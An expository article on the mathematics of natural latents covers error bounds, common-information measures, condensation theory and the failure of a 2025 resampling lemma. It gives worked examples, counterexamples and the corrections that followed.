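Factorization transfer works because, of all the distributions that factor according to a diagram, the product of P's own conditional probabilities is the closest to P. So for any distribution Q that factors this way, D(P‖Q) is at least the diagram's error. The bookkeeping rule follows from this bound. Let Q be the product that the first diagram gives for P, so that D(P‖Q) is the first diagram's error. If the first diagram implies the second, Q also satisfies the second, so the second diagram's error is at most D(P‖Q).

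The post originally listed several separate bookkeeping rules, including a false one that allowed any reordering within a group of fully connected variables. For example, reversing the arrow between A and B in C → A → B gives C → A ← B, which requires C and B to be independent. If all three variables are copies of one fair coin toss, the first diagram has no error and the second has an error of one bit. johnswentworth and Lorell corrected the post after a reader helped find the mistake. The rule holds when no arrow enters the group from outside, which was enough for the proof they needed.

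The sums in the table can be larger than the true error. The Frankenstein rule adds the full error of every diagram, although the result uses only some of each diagram's arrows. If we know the separate terms of each error, we can add only those for the arrows we keep. But often the bound can't be reduced by much. For example, with n copies of one coin toss, each copy shares one bit with the rest, so the joint independence rule gives a bound of n bits, while the true error is n − 1 bits.

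### A proof with its errors

The main reason for these rules was a theorem about noisy latents, which the previous section proved for two observables. With n observables, Λ mediates with error ε_med. The other latent, Λ', satisfies weak redundancy in its stochastic form, so Xi adds only εi bits about Λ' for someone who knows all the other observables. As before, the two latents are independent given the observables. The proof has four steps:

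1. For each i, stitch the mediation diagram to the diagram for the i-th redundancy condition. In the result, Λ points to every observable, and every observable except Xi points to Λ'. The error is ε_med + εi.
2. In this diagram, Xi is independent of everything else given Λ. By bookkeeping, we can replace it with a weaker diagram in the order Λ', Λ, X1, ..., Xn, where Xi has only Λ as a parent and every other variable has all its predecessors as parents. The error is no larger.
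3. All n of the weaker diagrams have the same order, so the Frankenstein rule applies. Take the arrows into X1 from the first, those into X2 from the second, and so on. The result is Λ' → Λ, with an arrow from Λ to each observable.
4. By bookkeeping again, Λ mediates between Λ' and the observables.

Adding the errors gives

I(X1,...,Xn;Λ'|Λ) ≤ n·ε_med + ε1 + ... + εn.

The mediation error appears n times because step 3 combines n diagrams, each of which already includes it. A direct calculation with entropies reduces this to (n − 1)·ε_med. For two observables, this is the bound in the previous section.

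### Why the bounds grow with the number of observables

A better proof could not remove the factor n − 1, because some cases reach the bound. Let the observables be 1,000 random bits, conditioned on the number of ones being even. Any 999 of them determine the last, so the whole string satisfies weak redundancy with no error. A constant mediates with an error of only one bit, because the individual entropies sum to 1,000 bits and the joint entropy is 999. But the constant carries no information about the string, so the loss is 999 bits, exactly as large as the bound allows.

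For a deterministic latent, the corresponding bound on H(Λ'|Λ) replaces each εi with the entropy of Λ' given all the observables except Xi. Suppose Λ' records whether a coin with a uniform prior on its bias favours heads. After 999 tosses, about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about Λ' remain on average. Summing over all 1,000 tosses gives a bound of about 41 bits, even though Λ' has only one bit of entropy. With the tosses grouped into two batches of 500, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend, each batch leaves about 0.058 bits, and the bound falls to about 0.12 bits.

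Grouping doesn't always help. If Λ' is the exact bias and we use stochastic errors, one toss adds only about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias once we know the other 999. The 1,000 errors then sum to about 0.7 bits, whereas two groups of 500 have errors of half a bit each, which sum to one bit. Grouping helps most when each error includes uncertainty that would remain even if we saw every observable, because the ungrouped bound counts that uncertainty once per observable.

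### What a small error guarantees

In the natural latent theorems, "X approximately determines Y" means that H(Y|X) is small. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this implies that some function of X equals Y with high probability. A short proof shows that it does.

Suppose we know that X = x and guess the most likely value of Y. No value has a higher probability than this guess, so the average of −log P(y|x), which is H(Y|X=x), is at least −log of the probability that the guess is right. The guess is therefore right with probability at least 2^(−H(Y|X=x)). Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Averaging over x, we get

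P(best guess is right) ≥ 2^(−H(Y|X)).

An error of 0.01 bits guarantees that the guess is right at least 99.3% of the time, 0.1 bits guarantees 93.3%, and one bit guarantees 50%. The chance of a wrong guess is also never more than half of H(Y|X), which is a sharper bound below one bit and raises the guarantee at 0.1 bits to 95%. No higher guarantee is possible at 0.1 bits, because if X determines Y nine times in ten and leaves a fair coin toss otherwise, the entropy is exactly 0.1 bits and the guess is wrong 5% of the time.

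The converse is false, because a guess can almost always be right even when the error is large. Suppose Y is a file of a million random bits, and X is a backup that is perfect 99.9% of the time and otherwise consists of unrelated random bits. Copying X gives the right file 999 times in 1,000, but H(Y|X) is about 1,000 bits, because all million bits are lost one time in 1,000. By Fano's inequality, if a guess is wrong with probability q and Y has m possible values, H(Y|X) is at most h(q) + q·log(m − 1), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A large error can therefore mean either that translation usually fails or that it rarely fails but loses many bits when it does. The probability of failure is worth calculating separately when latents have many possible values.

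A mediation error measures the dependence that remains between observables given Λ, not the chance of a wrong guess. If I(X1;X2|Λ) is 0.1 bits, then by Pinsker's inequality, treating the observables as independent given Λ changes the probability of any event by at most 0.19. At 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.06. The error also determines how quickly the dependence can be detected. At 0.1 bits per sample, someone who could see Λ would need about 66 independent samples, on average, to collect 100-to-1 evidence of it.

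### Zero probabilities

Moving a small probability into an impossible cell can destroy an exact natural latent, as the block table in the first section showed. By the same argument, dependent observables never have an exact natural latent if their table has no zeros.

The approximate theory removes this sudden break. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability δ, and let Λ = X1. The only non-zero error is H(Λ|X2) = h(δ), which goes to zero as δ does. It is 0.081 bits when δ is one in a hundred and 0.00002 bits when δ is one in a million. But the error shrinks more slowly than δ, so the ratio h(δ)/δ rises from about 8 bits in the first case to about 21 in the second.

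Factorization transfer also gives no bound when an idealized model Q assigns zero probability to something that can happen in P, because D(P‖Q) is then infinite. Suppose the two bits always agree in Q but disagree once in a million times in P. The error calculated directly in P is 0.00002 bits, but the rule can't bound it. To use an exact model as an approximation to a messier world, we therefore have to calculate the errors in the messier distribution.

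### Mixtures of distributions

The previous section showed that a 1% chance of one string copying another can make translation fail. johnswentworth gives a more extreme example, in which X1 and X2 are strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that X2 copies X1, Bob is almost certain that the two are independent, and each assigns probability 2^(−50) to the other's view. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's latent is X1 and Bob's is a constant, and each is natural in its owner's model to within about a billionth of a bit, but the two latents differ by a million bits. So no theorem can bound the difference between two agents' natural latents by the divergence between their predictions alone.

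One reader doubted that this is a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers model a whole system. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls it the main remaining loophole in the approximate theorems but points out that the agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment. In this example, observing one pair of strings would be enough if the same mechanism produces every pair. johnswentworth later proved a bound for latents built by a particular resampling procedure, but it grows with the number of observables and he considers it mediocre.

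A theorem on mixtures concerns when a latent that is natural over a mixture is also natural over each of its components. Let P be a mixture of distributions P1, ..., Pk with weights α1, ..., αk, and keep the rule P[Λ|X] that generates the latent fixed. Learning which component produced the data cannot increase the average uncertainty about Λ given Xi, so the weighted average of the components' redundancy errors is at most the mixture's redundancy error. If the mixture's error is ε, the error under Pj is therefore at most ε/αj. This bound is useful for a component with a weight of one half but weak for one with a tiny weight. In Alice's model, the independent component has weight 2^-50, so an error of a billionth of a bit over the mixture allows an error of about a million bits under independence. The actual error is also that large, because two independent strings carry no information about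 each other.

Mediation is harder, because learning which component produced the data can make the observables more dependent. Let X1 be a fair bit. In one component X2 equals X1, and in the other X2 is the opposite bit. In an equal mixture of the two components, X1 and X2 are independent, so a constant is a perfect natural latent. Within each component, the same constant has a mediation error of one bit.

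The theorem therefore requires the latent to stay natural when the weights change. If its errors are at most ε for every choice of weights, they are at most ε for each component, since we can put all the weight on one. The original statement also gives a condition that looks weaker, that the mediation error has zero slope as the weights change. With finitely many values, it is enough for the slope to be zero throughout a small region of positive weights, because the error is an analytic function of the weights, so if it is constant in that region, it is constant for all weights. Zero slope at a single set of weights is not enough. In the example with the two bits, the error is at its minimum in the equal mixture, so its slope there is zero, but the constant latent still fails in both components.

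The block label from the first section's table passes this test. If several distributions have the same two blocks and the same probabilities within each block, and differ only in how likely each block is, the label is an exact natural latent for each of them and for every mixture of them. If the probabilities within the blocks also vary, mixing can make the observables dependent within a block, so the label is no longer guaranteed to mediate.

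## Which other information-theoretic theorems say that two models must share a latent?

Information theorists studied the two conditions for a natural latent separately in the 1970s. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much information can be determined from either of two observables alone. Two years later, Wyner asked how much information a latent must carry to make the observables conditionally independent. Sam Eisenstat's recent theory of condensation deals with many latents, each shared by a different group of observables.

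### The largest redund and the smallest mediator

The Gács–Körner common information K(X1;X2) is the largest entropy H(U) of any variable U that X1 and X2 each determine exactly. This is the size of the largest exact redund, which information theorists call the common part. In a finite table, the common part is the cluster label from the first section. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) traces the idea to at least four independent early works, including Aumann's on common knowledge in game theory.

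The Wyner common information W(X1;X2) is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;Λ) over all exact mediators Λ. Suppose a sender has a private link to each of two receivers and a shared link to both, and one receiver wants X1 while the other wants X2. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) recounts Wyner's result that W is the lowest possible rate on the shared link when the total rate over the three links is at most H(X1,X2).

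The mutual information always lies between these two quantities, and the gaps on either side are errors we have already met. The chain rule gives, for any exact redund U and any exact mediator Λ,

I(X1;X2) = H(U) + I(X1;X2|U),

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

So K equals the mutual information minus the smallest mediation error of any exact redund. W equals the mutual information plus the smallest total stochastic redundancy error of any exact mediator. The cryptography paper *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states the second fact as a lemma.

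K therefore equals I(X1;X2) if and only if an exact deterministic natural latent exists, and W equals I(X1;X2) if and only if an exact stochastic one exists. As shown in the first section, each kind exists if and only if the other does, so either equality implies the other. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give the equivalent condition that K, W and I(X1;X2) are all equal if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given their common part.

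| Observables | K | I(X1;X2) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column of the two-block table | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Reports of two witnesses to a coin toss | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 2.124 |

For two fair bits that disagree with probability a, Wyner's information has a closed form, which *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) quotes:

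W = 1 + h(a) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2a))/2).

The two witnesses disagree 18% of the time, so the expression inside the last h is 0.1, which is each witness's error rate. W then equals the information that the reports carry about the coin, so no other exact mediator between the reports has a smaller total stochastic redundancy error than the coin. The coin's two errors are 0.211 bits each.

Karakasis and Saad (2026) object in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that both quantities measure how much two sets of data share without identifying what they share. The objection is fair when the three numbers differ, but when they are equal, the common part is a natural latent, and the uniqueness result determines it up to relabelling.

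### The double Markov lemma

The exact step from stochastic to deterministic latents is also classical. The double Markov lemma, from Csiszár and Körner's 1981 textbook on information theory, concerns a variable Λ for which I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are both zero. In other words, Λ → X1 → X2 and Λ → X2 → X1 are both Markov chains. The lemma then provides a variable U, determined by X1 alone and by X2 alone, such that

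I(Λ;X1,X2|U) = 0.

The two assumptions are the stochastic redundancy conditions, and U is the cluster label. The first section's argument, in which P[Λ|x1,x2] stays constant across connected cells, proves the lemma.

The lemma itself does not mention mediation, but we can add it in one line. Since both observables determine U, and Λ tells us nothing more about them once U is known,

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(U|Λ) + I(X1;X2|U).

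The mediation error of U is therefore never larger than that of Λ. If it is zero for Λ, it is zero for U, which is the exact form of the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem. The equation also covers a case between the exact and approximate theorems, where both redundancy errors are exactly zero but the mediation error of Λ can be any size. In that case, we can still replace the stochastic latent with a deterministic one without increasing the error.

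The lemma also explains a formula for K that Yu and Tan credit to Ahlswede and Körner. K is the maximum of I(X1,X2;Λ) over all latents that satisfy stochastic redundancy exactly. Allowing noise in the latent doesn't increase this maximum, because Λ can carry information about the observables only through U. W is the minimum of I(X1,X2;Λ) over exact mediators.

The original proofs of these results predate Lean by decades. The lemma requires both redundancy errors to be exactly zero, and the approximate theorem, proved in Lean in August 2026, needs a different argument.

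### Why a little noise destroys the common part

Let X1 be a string of 1,000 random bits and X2 a copy of it. Then K, I and W are all 1,000 bits. Now suppose the copying fails with probability one in a million, in which case X2 is a fresh random string. Every pair of strings then has positive probability, so all the cells of the table are connected and K drops to zero. The mutual information is still about 999.999 bits. W lies between that and 1,000 bits, because X1 is an exact mediator with 1,000 bits of entropy. In general, W is a continuous function of the joint distribution and K is not.

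Gács and Körner proved that allowing a small chance of error and working with long blocks of independent samples doesn't recover the common part. If two people each see one side of the samples and must compute the same value with probability close to one, they can still agree on at most K bits per sample in the limit of long blocks. With the copied strings, if each person uses their own string, they will almost always agree on one sample. But over a billion samples the copying will fail about a thousand times, so their full records will almost certainly differ.

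Approximate natural latents avoid this sudden break, as the previous section showed. In this example, the latent Λ = X1 has a redundancy error of about 0.001 bits per sample, however many samples there are.

### Gaussian observables

Jointly Gaussian variables are one of the few cases where all these quantities have simple formulas. For two observables with correlation ρ, strictly between −1 and 1,

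W = ½ log((1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|)) and I = ½ log(1/(1 − ρ²)).

The difference is log(1 + |ρ|), and K is zero. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit, but the best exact mediator still has a total stochastic redundancy error of almost one bit, or half a bit for each observable. This matches the error for the bias of the coin and its two batches of tosses because, for long batches, the bias and the two frequencies of heads are approximately Gaussian.

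*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, a post that previews a longer series, draws on this literature. Its first result is that in any nondegenerate jointly Gaussian system, a latent that satisfies the redundancy conditions exactly must be independent of everything else. The double Markov lemma leads us to expect this, since the common part is a constant.

The post also describes the best approximate latents for vectors of observables. It uses canonical correlation analysis (Hotelling, 1936), which transforms two Gaussian vectors into independent pairs of variables, each with its own correlation. Given a limit on the mediation error, the best latent reduces every strong correlation to a common residual level, the "waterline", and ignores pairs already below it. If the correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a limit of 0.444 bits puts the waterline at 0.5, so the latent describes the first two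 pairs. At 0.673 bits the waterline reaches 0.6, and the latent describes only the first. The post predicts that if correlations weaken with distance, the concepts shared by two distant observers will lose whole components one at a time instead of blurring gradually.

The post also claims to settle the stochastic-to-deterministic question for Gaussian observables, with errors that grow only linearly, but leaves the proofs to later posts. It acknowledges that the world is not even approximately Gaussian and that the lessons for other distributions are unclear.

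### Maximizing the information about each observable

A simpler result applies to any distribution. Let S = I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ), and suppose that Λ is a function of the observables. Then

H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2) = 2H(Λ) − S,

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − S.

Among latents with the same entropy, the one that maximizes S therefore minimizes both the total redundancy error and the mediation error. Finding a good natural latent then reduces to choosing an entropy and maximizing S. The same holds for n observables.

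The second equation fails if Λ contains noise, because I(X1,X2;Λ) must then replace H(Λ). The coin and the first witness's report both have one bit of entropy and both mediate perfectly between the reports. But S is 1.062 bits for the coin and 1.320 bits for the report, so the coin doesn't maximize S.

### Condensation: a latent for every group of observables

The theorems so far concern one latent shared by all the observables. But a model of a street scene might have one latent for the weather, which affects everything in view, and another for the shape of each tree. Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) allows one latent ΛS for every non-empty subset S of the observables, although most are usually constants. ΛS contributes only to the observables in S. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it.

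*Condensation*, a review by Demski (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the less text this takes in total, the better. Information that helps to answer several questions should therefore go in one notebook tagged with all of them, since otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

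For a set Q of observables, this cost is the conditioned score:

score(Q) = Σ H(ΛS | all ΛT with T strictly containing S),

where the sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. The conditioning means that a specialized notebook needn't repeat what is in the broader ones, which the clerk will fetch anyway. The score can never be less than H(XQ), the joint entropy of the observables in Q. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every Q.

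Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Three ways to store the words have these scores, in bits:

| Representation | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
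| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second representation is perfect. The third contains the right concept but assigns it to the wrong group of words.

The 2026 post *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that the gap between the score and its minimum has two parts. One is the entropy of the relevant latents given the observables in Q. The other is a KL divergence that measures dependence between latents that the broader latents above them don't explain. A condensation is therefore perfect if and only if every latent can be determined from any single observable it contributes to, and the latents form a Bayes net in which the parents of ΛS are the latents of larger sets containing S.

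### When two condensations must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat proves that for every set S of observables, Alice's latents for S and all sets containing it together determine Bob's latents for the same sets, and vice versa. The individual latents needn't match. In the example, Alice could store "cat" for the first word while Bob stores only "the first of the two words". Both have the same score, because Alice's extra bit is the topic, which her broader latent already contains.

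His objectivity theorem extends this to imperfect condensations. Its bound has two kinds of error term: the entropy of Alice's latents given various groups of observables, and the conditional mutual information between groups of Bob's latents. Applying Theorem 1 of Wentworth and Lorell's paper to a latent ΛA that Alice has for A = {1, 2} shows how both arise.

Bob's latents that contribute to X1 determine X1, and so nearly determine ΛA. The same is true of those that contribute to X2. These two groups of latents are nearly independent given the latents they have in common, so the common ones are a mediator and ΛA is a redund. By Theorem 1, Bob's common latents nearly determine ΛA, with an error of at most

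H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2) + I(Bob's latents for X1; Bob's latents for X2 | the common ones).

For a larger set A, we repeat the step for each further member, which gives |A| entropy terms and |A| − 1 mutual information terms. If both agents' scores are within ε of the minimum for every Q, each term is at most ε, so the total is at most (2|A| − 1)ε. As with weak redundancy, the bound grows with the number of observables.

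However, a low score is a strong requirement. Suppose the observables are single tosses of a coin, and the shared latent is the coin's bias to four binary digits. To answer a question about one toss, we have to read all four bits of the bias and about 0.7 bits more, although the toss itself has only one bit of entropy. So the bias scores very badly, even though it is a sensible concept.

The objectivity theorem can handle such cases because its entropy terms may use groups of observables instead of single ones. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) uses this freedom to define an almost perfect condensation. Such a condensation has a limited number of latents, and each can be approximately recovered from any sufficiently large sample of the observables it contributes to. Any two families of latents must also be nearly independent given the latents they share, if each family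 includes every latent broader than one already in it.

Eisenstat's example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice. One sum says little about either die, but many sums determine all the biases well. If two such condensations exist and their latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables, he expects a one-to-one match between the latents. Without that separation, each latent in one model is still determined by a small set of latents in the other. He says such theorems can be proved, but the post describes them only informally.

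A random walk shows why the weaker form is useful. Alice records the walk's position at the midpoint of the period, then at a point within each half, and so on. Bob does the same with different cut points. Alice's latents need not equal any of Bob's, but a few of Bob's positions at nearby times determine each of hers fairly well.

### Condensation and natural latents compared

Like the theorems about natural latents, the agreement theorems for condensation apply only to agents who share the same observables, divided in the same way. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show how to convert between natural latents and condensations. Given a natural latent Λ, assign it to the set of all observables and store each Xi separately. The score for a set Q then exceeds its minimum by

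H(Λ|XQ) + the mediation error of Λ for the observables in Q.

If the mediation error and each redundancy error are at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. Agreement between exact natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between perfect condensations.

In the other direction, combining all the latents that contribute to more than one observable gives an approximate natural latent in the weak sense, which can be recovered after dropping any one observable. Recovering it from each observable alone requires that almost no structure be shared by just some of the observables. For example, let a and b be independent fair bits, with X1 = a, X2 = (a, b) and X3 = b. A perfect condensation assigns a to the first two observables and b to the last two. No variable is a natural latent in the strong sense over all three, because X1 and X3 are independent. The pair (a, b) is a natural latent in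 the weak sense, but it doesn't record which observables share which bit.

Condensation can therefore describe more kinds of structure, but it cannot describe every distribution. For two observables, a perfect condensation exists only when an exact natural latent does. Three observables add a new obstacle, which Demski traces to negative interaction information, where conditioning on one variable makes two others more dependent. The first section's example of two fair coin flips and a record of whether they match has this property. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no latent with any content can be read off from each of two variables separately. But any two determine the third, so storing all three separately takes three bits when two are enough. No condensation of this distribution comes close to the minimum for every Q.

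Kirchner tested the score on features taken from small language models. Some of these features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each input with a few active features. On artificial data with known shared concepts, the autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the best possible saving over storing the raw data. On a task where the model had to remember which of 50 words came first, they did worse than principal component analysis, an older statistical method. These results suggest that the score can compare ways of extracting features, but Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

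## Does a noisy natural latent imply a deterministic one, and why did the 2025 proof fail?

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give the stronger guarantee of translation that Wentworth and Lorell want. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests finding a stochastic latent by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any of the three is a stochastic natural latent over the remaining pair, because the errors I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are the same three quantities whichever variable we call Λ. If every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good, a researcher could search for a stochastic latent and still get the stronger guarantee.

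In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of this conjecture. The proof had to show that if a stochastic natural latent over two observables has errors of at most ε, then a deterministic natural latent exists over the same observables with errors of roughly ε, though they would accept 2ε or 3ε. The bound had to hold for both small and large ε and go to zero as ε does. They might also have paid part of the money for a counterexample.

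Rounding a noisy latent, as with the late digits of a coin's bias, does not always give a deterministic one. In the example of the two witnesses, the coin is a noisy latent with only one bit, so it has no late digits to drop.

### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, with a factor of 9. It first replaces Λ with a latent that depends on X2 alone, then turns that latent into a function of X2.

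Resampling replaces Λ with a new value Λ', drawn from P[Λ|X2] without using the original value. If Λ is the bias of a coin and X2 is a batch of tosses, Λ' is a random guess at the bias based on that batch. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ' is P[X1,X2]·P[Λ|X2]. Since the draw uses only X2, the error I(Λ';X1|X2) is exactly zero.

To bound the other redundancy error, the proof uses a lemma published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. There, johnswentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then I(Λ';X2|X1) ≤ 9ε. The proof also uses this lemma for mediation. Keeping Λ and drawing a new X1 from P[X1|X2] gives the same joint distribution as keeping X1 and drawing a new Λ. We can therefore treat X1 as the latent and X2 and Λ as the observables, and the lemma gives I(X1;X2|Λ') ≤ 9ε.

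Next, the proof looks for a Pareto-optimal latent at least as good as Λ'. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent has a smaller error on one condition without a larger error on another. The proof takes such a latent to be the minimum of a weighted sum of the three errors and sets the derivative to zero. Since the latent depends only on X2, the resulting first-order condition is

w1·log(P[λ|x2]/P[λ|x1]) + w3·log(P[λ]/P[λ|x1]) = c(x1,x2)

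for every value λ that is possible given x2. Here w1 is the weight on I(Λ;X2|X1), w3 is the weight on the mediation error, and c does not depend on λ. If λ and λ* are both possible given x2, subtracting their conditions gives

w1·log(P[λ|x2]/P[λ*|x2]) = (w1 + w3)·log(P[λ|x1]/P[λ*|x1]) − w3·log(P[λ]/P[λ*]).

The left side depends only on x2 and the right side only on x1. The proof assumes that every combination of x1 and x2 is possible, so both sides must be constant. Therefore λ and λ* imply the same distribution over X1, and their relative probability is the same for every x2 that allows both. The difference between them is pure noise, and merging them does not increase any of the errors.

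After all such mergers, each x2 allows only one value of the latent Λ, so H(Λ|X2) = 0. It follows that H(Λ|X1,X2) = 0, so H(Λ|X1) equals the stochastic error I(Λ;X2|X1). The mediation error and H(Λ|X1) are then each at most 9ε.

### The flaw in the resampling lemma

The proof first shows that it is enough to prove the lemma for small errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise equal a fixed symbol that carries no information. This multiplies every redundancy error by p, both before and after resampling, so any counterexample would yield others with errors as small as we like.

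For distributions P and Q that are very close, D(P‖Q) in natural units is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)². Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality because it is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the distributions. The proof goes from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ|X1,X2], then to P[Λ|X1], then to P[Λ'|X1]. Each step has length at most √(ε/2), so the whole path has length at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring the 3 gives the factor of 9.

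Jeremy Gillen commented under the post that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and made him suspicious. In October 2025, he and Alfred Harwood showed that the Hellinger approximation fails after this step. The approximation requires the ratio P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome, but shrinking multiplies both probabilities by p and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q. As z goes to zero, the divergence and its approximation both go to zero, but the divergence remains about 2.2 times as large as the approximation. If the probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, the divergence is 4.2 times as large, and this multiple grows without limit as the factor increases.

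Gillen and Harwood found the flaw while trying to improve the proof's factor of 9. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they reported an example in which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the original redundancy errors. One of them had spent a day looking for a bug in his code before they confirmed the result with higher-precision arithmetic. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples in their own searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error.

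Wentworth and Lorell then varied the numbers and found that the ratio has no upper limit. The following distribution reproduces the formula they obtained:

| X1, X2 | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | a | a |
| 1, 1 | d | c |
| 1, 0 | rb | b |
| 0, 1 | c | c |

Set a = 1/4 and b = 10c, and let d make up the total. When c is tiny, the observables almost always agree. If both are 0, Λ is a fair coin toss, and if both are 1, it is almost certainly 0. In the rare case where X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, Λ equals 1 only once in r + 1 times. But resampling looks only at X2, so Λ' equals 1 about half the time. This makes a value that is very surprising given X1 about (r + 1)/2 times as common in that case. As c goes to zero, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the two original redundancy errors approaches

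5(r + 1)/11.

At r = 20 the limit is about 9.5, which already breaks the lemma. At r = 20 million the limit is about 9 million, but the ratio approaches it extremely slowly. With c = 10^(-91), the value in Wentworth and Lorell's posted code, the ratio in this table is about 137.

The latent in this table is a poor mediator, with an error of about 0.69 bits, so we might hope that the lemma holds for latents that also mediate well. Gillen and Harwood had an example against this too. In it, the new error was more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors and 3.39 times their sum. A simpler distribution shows that even perfect mediation doesn't help:

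| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1 − 2μ | μ |
| X1 = 0 | 0 | μ |

Let Λ = X1. This latent mediates perfectly, and X1 determines it. Its only error is I(Λ;X1|X2) = 2μ bits, because X1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X2 = 0. Resampling Λ from X2 gives Λ', which is a fair coin toss whenever X2 = 0, so it differs from X1 with probability μ. Half of these cases have X1 = 1 and Λ' = 0. Each of those contributes about log(1/μ) bits, so the new error I(Λ';X2|X1) is about ½μ·log(1/μ), plus a small multiple of μ.

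The ratio of the new error to the old total grows without bound as μ shrinks. It is about 5 when μ is 10^(-6), 10 when μ is 10^(-12), and 20 when μ is 10^(-24). The lemma assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, but we can meet this condition by putting far smaller probabilities in the empty cells, which hardly changes the errors.

### What remained of the proof

Without the lemma, the 2025 proof doesn't bound either of the errors that remain after resampling. The argument for merging values can't replace the lemma, because that argument starts from a latent with one redundancy error of exactly zero. In a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, its author called the resampling step "load bearing", since Pareto-optimal latents in general don't allow this kind of merging.

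The merging argument also has a gap. Let X1 be a fair coin toss and X2 a witness's report of it that is wrong one time in ten. Let Λ' be the account of someone who hears only the report and repeats it wrongly one time in ten. Since Λ' depends only on X2, one redundancy error is zero. The other redundancy error and the mediation error are each 0.211 bits.

According to the proof, some function of X2 does at least as well as Λ' on every condition. But up to relabelling, the only functions of X2 are a constant and X2 itself. Neither does as well as Λ' on every condition, since the constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits and X2 has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits.

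The mistake is in the weights. A small departure from exact redundancy increases the redundancy error only in proportion to the square of the change, while the other errors can fall in direct proportion to it. If the other errors have any positive weight, a small enough departure can therefore lower the weighted sum. The second-hand account is Pareto-optimal or has a Pareto-optimal improvement, but that optimum minimizes a weighted sum only if all the weight is on the error that is already zero. The first-order condition is then just 0 = 0, which doesn't justify merging anything. The algebra is correct for latents that satisfy the condition with positive weights, but the proof doesn't show that a suitable latent of this kind exists.

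None of this refutes the conjecture, because in the table with μ the original latent X1 is already deterministic, with a total error of only 2μ bits. The lemma fails because resampling adds noise to a latent that had none. While investigating the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that "a pretty big chunk of our theory" had a fatal flaw. This was too pessimistic, since their translation theorems don't use the lemma and the 2026 Lean proof established the conjecture.

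### The earlier method of calculating latents

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier method for calculating natural latents also uses resampling, but it doesn't depend on the false lemma. For each of three or more observables, it draws a new value X'i from that observable's distribution given all the others. The new values together form the latent X'. Suppose some latent over three observables mediates to within ε_med, and each observable alone gives all but ε_red bits of the information that the three together give about that latent. Then the redundancy errors of X' are at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The mediation error between any one observable and the rest is no larger than the corresponding redundancy error.

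This proof is sound because X'3 has exactly the same joint distribution with X1 and X2 as X3 has. For example,

I(X2;X'3|X1) = I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

The rest follows from the chain rule and the theorem about noisy latents in the section on approximation errors. In the false lemma, by contrast, the joint distribution of X1 and the resampled Λ' can be very different from that of X1 and Λ.

The method fails for two observables, a case its proof doesn't cover but that Wentworth and Lorell expected to work as well. The table with μ gives a counterexample. With two observables, X'1 is a draw from P[X1|X2], which is the Λ' of that example, so the errors of X' are not within any constant factor of the best possible.

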